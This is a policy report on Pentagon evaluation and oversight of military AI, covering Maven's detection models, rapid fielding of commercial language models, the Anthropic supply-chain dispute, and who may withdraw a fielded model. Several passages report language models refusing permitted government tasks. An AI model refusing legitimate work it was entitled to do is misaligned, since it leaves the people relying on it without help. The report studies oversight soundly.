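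### Who supplies and scores Maven's models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines those detections with other data and helps staff turn them into strike requests. Every combatant command was using the platform by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official said the platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

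During the Scarlet Dragon work, the contractor ECS Federal recruited and dropped algorithm suppliers based on feedback from troops and the program. At least 21 companies took part, and the program sometimes gave several of them the same task to see which did best. Troops therefore influenced the choice of supplier without controlling the contracts.

Combatant commands had no say over what Project Maven's suppliers did. Google left the project in 2019 after its employees protested, and another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Kraus (2026) recounts this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

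Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, said in September 2026, "We're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out." Operators then rework the process around the algorithms, Stanley said.

In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the AI office more of the responsibility. He ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. NGA was to hand the system's administration and oversight to a program office inside the AI office, and the Army was to manage the contracts. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

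The AI office now runs the system and also writes the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI. GAO notes that the office has been part of the research and engineering directorate since August 2025. Feinberg told that directorate to take over the system's cybersecurity authorization from NGA. These changes don't prevent an outside test, but they give the directorate that runs the system responsibilities that NGA used to hold.

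The arrangement may also be temporary, because the AI office's program office leads Maven only until Feinberg approves a wider plan for linking the military's sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Emelia Probasco told the outlet that Maven had succeeded partly because it had "very little structure." That is a fair reason not to burden it with procedure, but a tool with 100,000 users needs more structure than an experiment in one corps.

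NGA also scores models through an accreditation program. By May 2025 it had accredited two, including one that its own Maven program used. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted Whitworth as saying that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures." Sound procedures don't guarantee that a model works in a particular theater. The agency ran a further accreditation campaign for computer-vision models until July 21, 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

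### What the public figures on Maven measure

Little public data shows how often Maven's models are right, and the clearest figures are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

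These figures may come from different places, since Trajectory Magazine describes a deployment to the Middle East and Manson describes one to Somalia. But they could also both be true of the same model. Imagine 1,000 patches of ground, 100 of which contain a vehicle:

| | Model draws a box | Model draws no box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle present | 80 | 20 |
| No vehicle | 180 | 720 |

accuracy = (80 + 720) ÷ 1,000 = 0.80

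share of boxes that are wrong = 180 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 0.69

The model is right about 80% of the patches, mostly because it correctly ignores empty ground, but more than two-thirds of its boxes are wrong. An "accuracy" figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how the testers calculated it.

More recent figures mostly measure speed and volume. In 2025 Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but that the best way to measure progress was how quickly the models ran. The delay in running them had fallen by 80% in a year. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran. These gains matter to a command that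 needs to act quickly, but a model could deliver all of them while making more mistakes than the one it replaced.

### How units decided when to trust Maven

The first special operators to receive Maven's software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

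Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps were also skeptical at first, and learned with experience when the models were unreliable. They noticed one algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In these favorable cases, users evaluated and restricted the models faster than a formal retest could have.

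In 2021 and 2022 Maven went from more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in the war in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. The algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Even so, the corps came to rely heavily on Maven. On its busiest day, the corps passed the Ukrainians 267 "points of interest," its term for possible targets.

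Operators could also trust the software too much. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. The targeter may have been right to accept most of them, but someone who accepts everything is no longer checking the model, even if the command's rules still require a human decision.

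The pressure to go faster will probably continue. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Are users the best judges?

The strongest reason to let users evaluate a model is that they know how much each kind of mistake matters. A tester who knew only that most of Maven's early detections were wrong might have rejected it. The special operators using it knew that an analyst could dismiss a false alarm at a glance, and that finding one hidden person could save a life. They also knew which errors would get somebody killed, and they were the ones at risk.

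Users who know the consequences of a model's mistakes may still not know how many it makes, because they rarely learn whether each detection was correct. Maven can store assessments of the damage after a strike, which may reveal what was really there, but those cover only the targets that were struck. Vehicles that the model misses usually leave no record.

The records that exist of how often analysts accept a model's detections can mislead commanders. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes and 80 of them contain a vehicle. An analyst who checks every box accepts 80. A rushed analyst checks only half of them, rejects the ten bad ones in that half, and accepts the other 90, including the 50 left unchecked. A commander who judged the model by its acceptance rate would conclude that it worked better for the rushed analyst, who accepted ten false detections.

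Kane and Chaudhry warn about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and argue that language models make it worse by giving polished recommendations with precise coordinates. They also point out that operators bypass tools they don't trust. Bypassing a bad tool protects the unit, but unless somebody reports the reason, other units will have to discover the problem themselves.

Commands also have a reason to keep a tool they depend on. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data. If staff no longer have those systems or have forgotten how to use them, switching Maven off means losing much more than one set of algorithms. A commander might reasonably keep using a model that had become worse because the alternative was worse still. That would be a decision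 to accept a risk, and it shouldn't count as a finding that the model is fit for use.

A commander's praise is hard to use as evidence. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran campaign. That may well be true, but confirming it would require an estimate of how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

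Users should have a lot of influence over decisions about whether a model is useful and when to restrict it, but somebody else should measure its errors. Commands could help by slipping images with known answers into analysts' normal work, which would show both what the model missed and whether the analysts were still checking its output.

### How Special Operations Command buys and tests

Combatant commands generally use what the services buy, and US Special Operations Command is the main exception. Section 167 of Title 10 lets its commander develop and acquire equipment "peculiar" to special operations, which the services don't supply for general use. The command has its own acquisition executive and budget for this, and can also arrange for a military department to run a purchase on its behalf. It still gets much of its ordinary equipment from the services and adapts it when needed.

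If the command bought the vehicle detector as special operations equipment, its own acquisition staff would control the contract and budget, and units under the same commander would use the detector. Feedback from those units could reach the buyer quickly, and the commander could fund a retest instead of asking a military service for one.

Instruction 5000.98 still applies, so the command must test the detector through a designated test agency or "operational test organization." The second option matters because service test agencies report to service chiefs, and a combatant command has no service chief. The paragraph that assigns these duties doesn't require the organization to be outside the command, so its staff could answer to the commander who bought the detector. The command could also use a service's test agency, which would answer to a different leader.

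If the Director put a combatant command's program on the oversight list, the outside analysis would matter more than it does for a service's program, because the command would be both buyer and user, leaving no separate user who might complain about the purchase.

### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

Secretary Hegseth proposed a much broader version of this arrangement on September 30, 2026. Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Operators and companies would improve equipment together in short cycles, and units near the front would have more say over spending.

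A planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and reports directly to Hegseth. Under its November 30 memo, the Pentagon aims to discuss the new authorities with Congress by December 31, choose a commander by January 7, and reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, Vincent reported. Each service would also create a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

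There are good reasons to combine the roles. Drones and the defenses against them change fast, and the Scarlet Dragon exercises suggest that developers improve software faster when they work beside its users. One commander would also be clearly accountable if a drone failed. At present, the command can blame the service, and the service can blame how the command used the drone.

The risk is that all four evaluation powers could end up under that commander. For the loitering munition in the previous section, the command's program manager would write the retest criteria, a test organization inside the command might judge the results, the command's acquisition executive would approve the new version, and the commander would decide whether to stop using it. An officer who found that the munition attacked the wrong vehicles would be criticizing a weapon their own commander had chosen, bought and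 sent into combat.

Some outside checks would remain. The senior review of autonomous weapons would apply to the munition, at least when officials first fielded it, and the Director could put it on the oversight list. But the Director's office has lost much of its staff, and the senior reviewers see an update only if the weapon's owner submits it.

The new command's approved mission includes building unmanned systems and delivering "persistent combat power," which could mean fighting with these systems or mainly supplying them to others. If Central Command received and used the munition, its commander would be an outside user with good reason to report a fault. That check would disappear if the new command ran the strikes itself.

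### What Congress must still decide

Setting up the command requires legislation, according to Vincent. Title 10 already lets a president establish combatant commands, so the clearest need for legislation is probably to give the command the power to buy equipment as a military service does. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities", according to the Project Agincourt memo. The command might then start work with delegated powers before Congress has decided who should test its systems.

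The Senate Armed Services Committee had already backed a similar idea in June. Its defense bill would create a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The start-up funds depend on a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

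Congress would also have to decide how much the command may buy. Special Operations Command's authority covers a specialized kind of equipment, but a similar power over all unmanned systems could extend into every service. It could also overlap with the work of the portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth had put that manager in charge only that summer, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

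The most important decision for evaluation is who would run the command's operational tests. Congress could let the command designate its own test organization or require it to use one that reports to someone else. The second option needn't slow the command down much, because outside testers could still work within its development cycles and exercises.

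## Who evaluates commercial models that change every few weeks?

The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Anthropic's Claude test each new version before staff may use it, according to court records, which don't describe testing of any other commercial model. But the Pentagon's detailed test procedures for AI don't cover generative models, and its goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release leaves time for little beyond automated tests. Its AI office writes guidance on testing, but in early 2026 it had filled only three of its ten posts for overseeing responsible use. Suppliers also decide much of what a model will and won't do before any tester sees it. A dispute over how much suppliers should decide led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain in 2026.

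### What the test manual leaves out

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI" as well as generative AI. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results instead of showing it the right answers. Companies commonly train language models this way, so the manual excludes these models as both generative AI and reinforcement learning.

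There are good technical reasons for leaving language models out. A box drawn by the vehicle detector either contains a vehicle or doesn't. But if a command uses a language model to turn the detector's output into a daily summary of enemy movements, the summary could leave out a convoy, invent one, or describe a real one misleadingly. Two experts might disagree about whether a vague sentence counts as an error, and the model may write a different summary each time it gets the same prompt.

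An independent test dataset would also be hard to arrange. Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, and testers who can't see all of that text can't check whether it contains their questions. The testers could instead write new questions or use classified reports that the company has never had.

Instruction 5000.98 covers generative AI, but it calls for findings about a unit carrying out a mission, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single mission. A model that summarizes vehicle movements well might be bad at estimating how much fuel a convoy needs. Testers can judge whether it is fit for either job, but they can't sensibly declare it fit for general use.

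### What fits into 30 days

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In it, he told the AI office to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release," and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. One of the strategy's seven lead projects is GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American models at every classification level.

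Hegseth argued that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." The argument is stronger for language models than for most military software because language models have improved so quickly. If a new version makes half as many mistakes, every week of delay leaves staff using the worse one. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed test and evaluation among the areas where rules can slow fielding, and ordered a board that meets monthly and can waive rules not required by law.

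A full operational test won't fit into that 30-day schedule, since the Army's full reports alone can take 60 days. The schedule also has to cover contracting, security checks and installation. Testers could gain time if companies gave them each model before its public release, which the strategy doesn't rule out.

Automated and expert-graded tests can fit. Suppose testers keep 400 questions about vehicle movements, with answers that analysts have checked. The current model answers 360 correctly and the new one 368, which is a gain of two percentage points. The new model gets 24 questions right that the old one got wrong, but it also gets 16 wrong that the old one got right. The 95% margin of error on the gain is:

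1.96 × √(24 + 16 − 8² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.031

That is larger than the gain, so the new model might actually be slightly worse. With the same pattern of answers, testers would need about 960 questions to be confident of an improvement. If an expert took ten minutes to grade each answer, grading the new model's answers would take 160 hours, or one week for four experts. That is feasible if the department already has the questions and the experts.

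The 16 new errors may matter more than the average. If most of them involved vehicles crossing rivers, a unit that watched river crossings would be better off with the old model. A test that reported only the overall score would hide this, and the unit couldn't keep the old model if the platform replaced it for everybody.

Thirty days is too short to learn how people's habits change. Staff might check the new model's summaries carefully for two weeks and then stop because the summaries read so well. Testers could look for this after deployment, but a newer model might have arrived by then. If four companies each released a model every eight weeks, testers would have to start an evaluation every two weeks on average and would usually have two under way.

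The strategy relies partly on usage to sort good tools from bad ones. Hegseth ordered the AI office to set metrics for how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions. Those metrics will largely determine which systems the department funds or drops. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, aimed at models with ideological "tuning," but set no similar deadline for measuring how often a model is wrong. Heavy use can show that a model is convenient, but it may also occur because the model's mistakes are hard to notice.

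### Who tests a new model before staff use it

Hegseth's strategy doesn't name an evaluator for the models on GenAI.mil. The best public account of how the Pentagon tests a commercial model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. That account covers versions of Claude that the military used through other platforms, so testing on GenAI.mil may work differently.

The department and outside cloud providers run security tests on each new Claude model for the military and evaluate it before approving it for operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.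 This account is based on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not dispute.

This arrangement keeps the company from grading its own model, which is the most basic kind of independence. Anthropic also can't see the prompts the department sends to Claude, so testers can reuse a good question without showing it to the developer. That protection would be weaker for a model run on its developer's servers.

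It is less clear how independent the evaluators are of everyone else. The court attributed the evaluations to the department without identifying an office, so the evaluators might work for a test organization or for the people who want to deploy the model. Cloud providers also test Claude. The court didn't name them, but Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of Anthropic, according to the disclosure statement in the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). A provider that sold access to a model and owned part of its developer would not be independent in the way that a service test agency is.

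### What the AI office can order

The AI office is the obvious candidate to run these evaluations for the whole department. Under Manual 5000.101, it issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and it works with the Director on common tools. According to GAO, the office sets policy on responsible use, and the services, agencies and commands carry it out.

The duties that the manual gives the office don't include the power to make a component stop using a model. The January strategy doesn't add that power, although it strengthens the office in other ways. The office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and a component that refuses must justify its refusal within seven days. The office has more practical control over software it runs itself, such as the Maven Smart System, where it could presumably remove a bad model directly.

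The office has also moved down the hierarchy. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Feinberg reassigned it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Feinberg said the purpose was to drive AI adoption.

That purpose could conflict with evaluation. The under secretary, Emil Michael, now supervises the office that writes the testing guidance. He also receives monthly reports on the pace of the lead AI projects, and he set out to negotiate the terms on which Anthropic would supply its models. An official with all three jobs can settle disagreements quickly. But if the AI office concluded that a new model needed another month of testing, it would report the delay to the person responsible for speed.

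### What the October 2026 audit found

The office has few people for this work. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for responsible AI, including an ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports on GAO's October audit. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that summarizes the full audit.

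These posts belong to a division whose tasks include assessing, testing and monitoring AI. It is also supposed to streamline rules that slow adoption. The division shares oversight of the 378 reported uses of AI with staff in each component, but three employees can't give much help to that many projects.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum in which components could have helped each other, also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during the gap. The council is meeting again but has no charter. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

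GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, and four said their project had no requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

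The ten cases are less than 3% of the 378, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. They also included automatic target recognition, so not all were commercial language models. The survey can't show how common the problem is, only that some people close enough to a project to answer the survey about it didn't know whether anyone would monitor it.

The audit found that nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But it also recorded two problems that such bodies can't fix. The Marine Corps reported that it couldn't get the tools for responsible AI on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

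GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with its own staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

### How a supplier can change a model

A company that makes a missile can't do much to it after delivery. What a company can do to a language model depends largely on who runs the computers:

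| The company's action | Model on the company's servers | Copy on a government-controlled system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases a new version | May replace the old one automatically | No effect until officials install it |
| Retires the old version | Users may lose it | The copy can keep running, perhaps without support |
| Adds a filter that blocks some requests | Can take effect at once | No effect unless officials install it |
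| Trains the model to refuse some tasks | Arrives with the new version | Arrives with the new version |
| Forbids some uses in the contract | Binds users | Binds users |

In the middle column, a company can change a fielded system without any military decision. A program manager whose summary tool uses such a model might find on Monday that the version testers approved on Friday no longer exists. The contract could require notice or let the department keep a fixed version for a set period. Without such terms, the department's trigger criteria would apply only after the change, and only if somebody noticed it.

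The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a military version of Claude after the department deploys it. The company cannot patch the model either, so to change Claude's behavior it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Testers can examine each new model before anyone uses it, which makes these changes easier to control than a stream of small patches.

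A fixed copy of a model can still become outdated as conditions change, even though the court accepted that a deployed model cannot "degrade or change on [its] own." For example, a model trained in 2025 wouldn't know about a weapon the enemy introduced in 2026.

The supplier's influence before delivery is harder to remove. Companies train models to refuse some requests, and users may discover a refusal only when they need the answer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody was in danger, but a similar refusal during a battle could be serious.

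Testers can look for refusals but can't rule them out. If they ran 3,000 realistic prompts and the model refused none, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the same rule that applied to the loitering munition. If one in ten of GenAI.mil's three million intended users sent a single prompt each day, that rate would mean 300 refusals a day.

### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

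The dispute began over permitted uses of the model, not a bad test result. The department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department insisted on the right to "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy required similar wording, "any lawful use," in every department contract for AI services.

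Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the proposals came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

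The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier limit lawful operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In a March 2 memo, Michael added technical concerns that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party." He also objected that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

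On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer told the whole department to remove its products within 180 days. But the district court found nothing in the government's files to explain why the department's own tests wouldn't catch drift or hidden biases.

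Each side has won in court. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation under one statute was arbitrary. By then the government had dropped its argument about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

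On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from performing government tasks "on more than one occasion." The majority also cited the disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer had warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

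Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The exclusion remains in force for now. The court apparently had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

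The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because one describes a model after deployment and the other describes its training. Every supplier shapes its models in training. Whatever the department thinks of a particular company, it can reduce the resulting risk by testing each version and keeping a second supplier ready.

Anthropic's claim about autonomous warfare was partly a judgment about whether its model was fit for that use, and it enforced that judgment through a contract. Independent testers could have checked it. The Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier shouldn't make the final decision, since the supplier sees neither the mission nor the alternatives. But a model can still do a lawful task badly. When the department removes suppliers' limits from its contracts, its own evaluators have to find the uses for which a model isn't ready. The department could require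 suppliers to disclose the failures they know about without letting them forbid any use.

Replacing Claude with another company's model is a bigger change than updating it to a new version, so any system that relied on Claude would need a fresh evaluation. Hegseth's strategy calls for software whose parts can be swapped at commercial speed, which makes a new model easier to install but doesn't show whether the system still works as well.

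### What Memorandum 11 requires of suppliers

In June 2026, the White House made the Pentagon's concern about suppliers general policy in Memorandum 11. The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

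The wording leaves some doubt about how much a company may change. The memorandum covers only material modifications and doesn't define the term, so a company could decide for itself that retraining a model was not material. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a broader rule under which no entity can disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval." Under that rule, a company might need approval even to fix a spelling mistake in a menu.

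The memorandum also doesn't identify who in the government must approve a change. A contracting officer could approve one without any testing, after reading a notice from the company. For the rule to work as a check on performance, the contract would have to name an approver and give testers time to examine the new version before approval. It would also help to define a material change by measurable effects, such as different answers to more than 2% of a fixed set of questions, rather than by the company's description of the change.

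A company that runs a model on its own servers can still technically change it, even if a contract clause forbids that. Running a copy on government systems comes closer to removing that ability, as the Claude case shows. Even then, if the company trained the model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, it hasn't modified the model after delivery, so only the ban on preventing use might apply.

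Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls termination the backstop for the ban on "kill switches." Because ending a contract may also deprive troops of a model they depend on, agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing arrangements. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, which would make a termination less disruptive but would give testers more models to evaluate.

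### The common test methods

The White House also ordered common methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI across the national security agencies, due October 3, 2026, 120 days after the memorandum. The methods must cover "sustainment," the period after fielding, so they could address repeated testing of a changing model as well as its first approval.

The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, shares the job with the Director of National Intelligence. The memorandum gives no role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation or the AI office. The agencies in charge know security and intelligence well, but the operational test director's staff and the service test agencies have more experience judging whether ordinary troops can carry out a mission with a new tool. Methods written without them might be better at measuring whether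 an enemy can steal or corrupt a model than whether a tired analyst notices its mistakes.

The president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication, and publication is required only "where appropriate." Some secrecy makes sense, since published test questions would soon end up in training data. But companies need to know roughly what the tests measure, and Congress needs enough detail to judge whether they are any good.

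Common methods could save a lot of time. If every agency scored a new model the same way, one agency could test the model's general abilities and share the results, and the others could spend their 30 days on the tasks their own staff would give it. Common methods still wouldn't determine who has to run a test or what score is good enough.

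## Who can take a fielded model out of use?

Several officials can stop the use of a fielded model, but the clearest powers apply when software is insecure or equipment is physically dangerous. The department's testing, cybersecurity and software rules don't require any particular official to stop the use of a model that is secure and safe to run but has become inaccurate. The program manager can restore an earlier version, a commander can tell the command's own staff to stop using the model, and the Secretary can order everyone to stop. But the manager and the commander may both depend on the model, and the Secretary may never hear about the problem.

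### Revoking an authorization to operate

Before software runs on a military network, a senior official called the authorizing official must accept its security risk and grant an authorization to operate. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), that official may "downgrade or revoke" the authorization at any time "if risk conditions or concerns so warrant."

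The authorizing official has the strongest written power to stop software, and can use it without waiting for a new test or getting the program manager's agreement. Services, agencies and commands may operate only systems with a current authorization, and program managers must enforce the official's decisions. The official must work for the government and can't delegate the decision. The U.S. Army (2025) describes the authorizing official as the only person in an organization who can accept a system's security risk, so a general who wants the software back can't accept the risk in the official's place.

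The Army has threatened to use this power widely. In *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025), the U.S. Army's information office warned that it would take financial systems offline if they failed cybersecurity audits and keep them there until their owners fixed them. Some faults had turned up in several audits, so officials had evidently tolerated them for a while.

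The Department of Defense prefers to choose authorizing officials from the organizations that own the mission, not only from information technology offices. Someone responsible only for security would have little reason to accept any risk. But this preference could leave the decision about the vehicle detector to someone whose organization relies on it.

The power to revoke an authorization can also be too broad to remove a single model, because components of a system get a security assessment but don't need their own authorization. If the detector were one component of a larger targeting platform, the authorizing official would have to make its removal a condition of the platform's authorization or shut down the whole platform.

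### Does inaccuracy count as a security risk?

An authorizing official could argue that "risk conditions or concerns" includes poor model performance. The wording is broad, and the official must weigh risks to operations and people, not just to data. A detector that misses trucks can endanger troops even if nobody has hacked it.

But the narrower reading is probably right. The Department of Defense defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of harm from an attack or breach in an organization's network. It leaves functionality testing to separate rules, and the authorization process is supposed to inform operational testing without replacing it. The authorizing official's assessors check security controls and don't normally have test data such as 800 labelled vehicles.

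The cause of the errors might therefore decide who can act, even if the detector missed the same number of trucks in each case. If an enemy had corrupted the detector's training data, the authorizing official would have a strong case for revoking the authorization. If the enemy had instead covered its trucks with netting designed to fool the model, the case would be weaker, because nobody would have breached a network. The Department of Defense does, however, call this kind of deception "evasion" in its AI manual and tell testers to include it in survivability tests. If snow had covered the trucks, there would be no attacker.

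### Has the 2026 guidance changed this?

The power to revoke an authorization appears to be intact, although the process around it is changing. In 2025 the Department of Defense introduced a new approach to cybersecurity that, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, replaces the old framework. The department describes it as a five-phase process in which automated monitoring starts at deployment and dashboards show threats in real time. But the 2022 instruction was still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, in a version with entries up to September 1, 2026.

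More changes are likely. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department was overhauling both the framework and the authorization process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that Davies is replacing the White House's national cyber director, so someone else may have to finish the overhaul.

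Davies's main addition so far is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8. It covers software throughout its life and leaves authorizing officials in charge of authorizations. For example, they must issue and maintain an authorization for any commercial software that a supplier runs as an online service.

The instruction also requires the service, agency or command responsible for each AI-enabled capability to define measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them while the capability is in operation. Unlike the AI test manual, the instruction doesn't exclude generative AI. But it doesn't name an official who must act when a model falls below its benchmark, or set a deadline for acting.

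The same instruction sets stricter rules for security. Software must have evidence of its components, build integrity and security as a "condition for operation," and suppliers must report critical vulnerabilities as a condition of continued use. A company that discovered its detector was missing more trucks would have no equivalent duty to report it. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for code they generate with AI, but this does not establish who can take a faulty model out of use.

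Continuous authorization, which the department encourages, may make the authorizing official less likely to notice a bad version. According to MeriTalk, it lets an organization keep deploying new subsystems that stay within agreed risk tolerances. A program can then replace a bad model quickly because nobody has to sign a new authorization, but the official may never look at a particular version. The official could ask for a minimum recall among the tolerances, but the monitoring MeriTalk describes is about security.

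### Airworthiness and weapon safety

Officials responsible for physical safety can act quickly across a whole fleet. Under Pentagon policy, each military department has an airworthiness authority that decides whether an aircraft design is safe to fly and within what limits. In December 2023 the US military grounded all its V-22 Osprey aircraft a week after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen, and kept them grounded for about three months.

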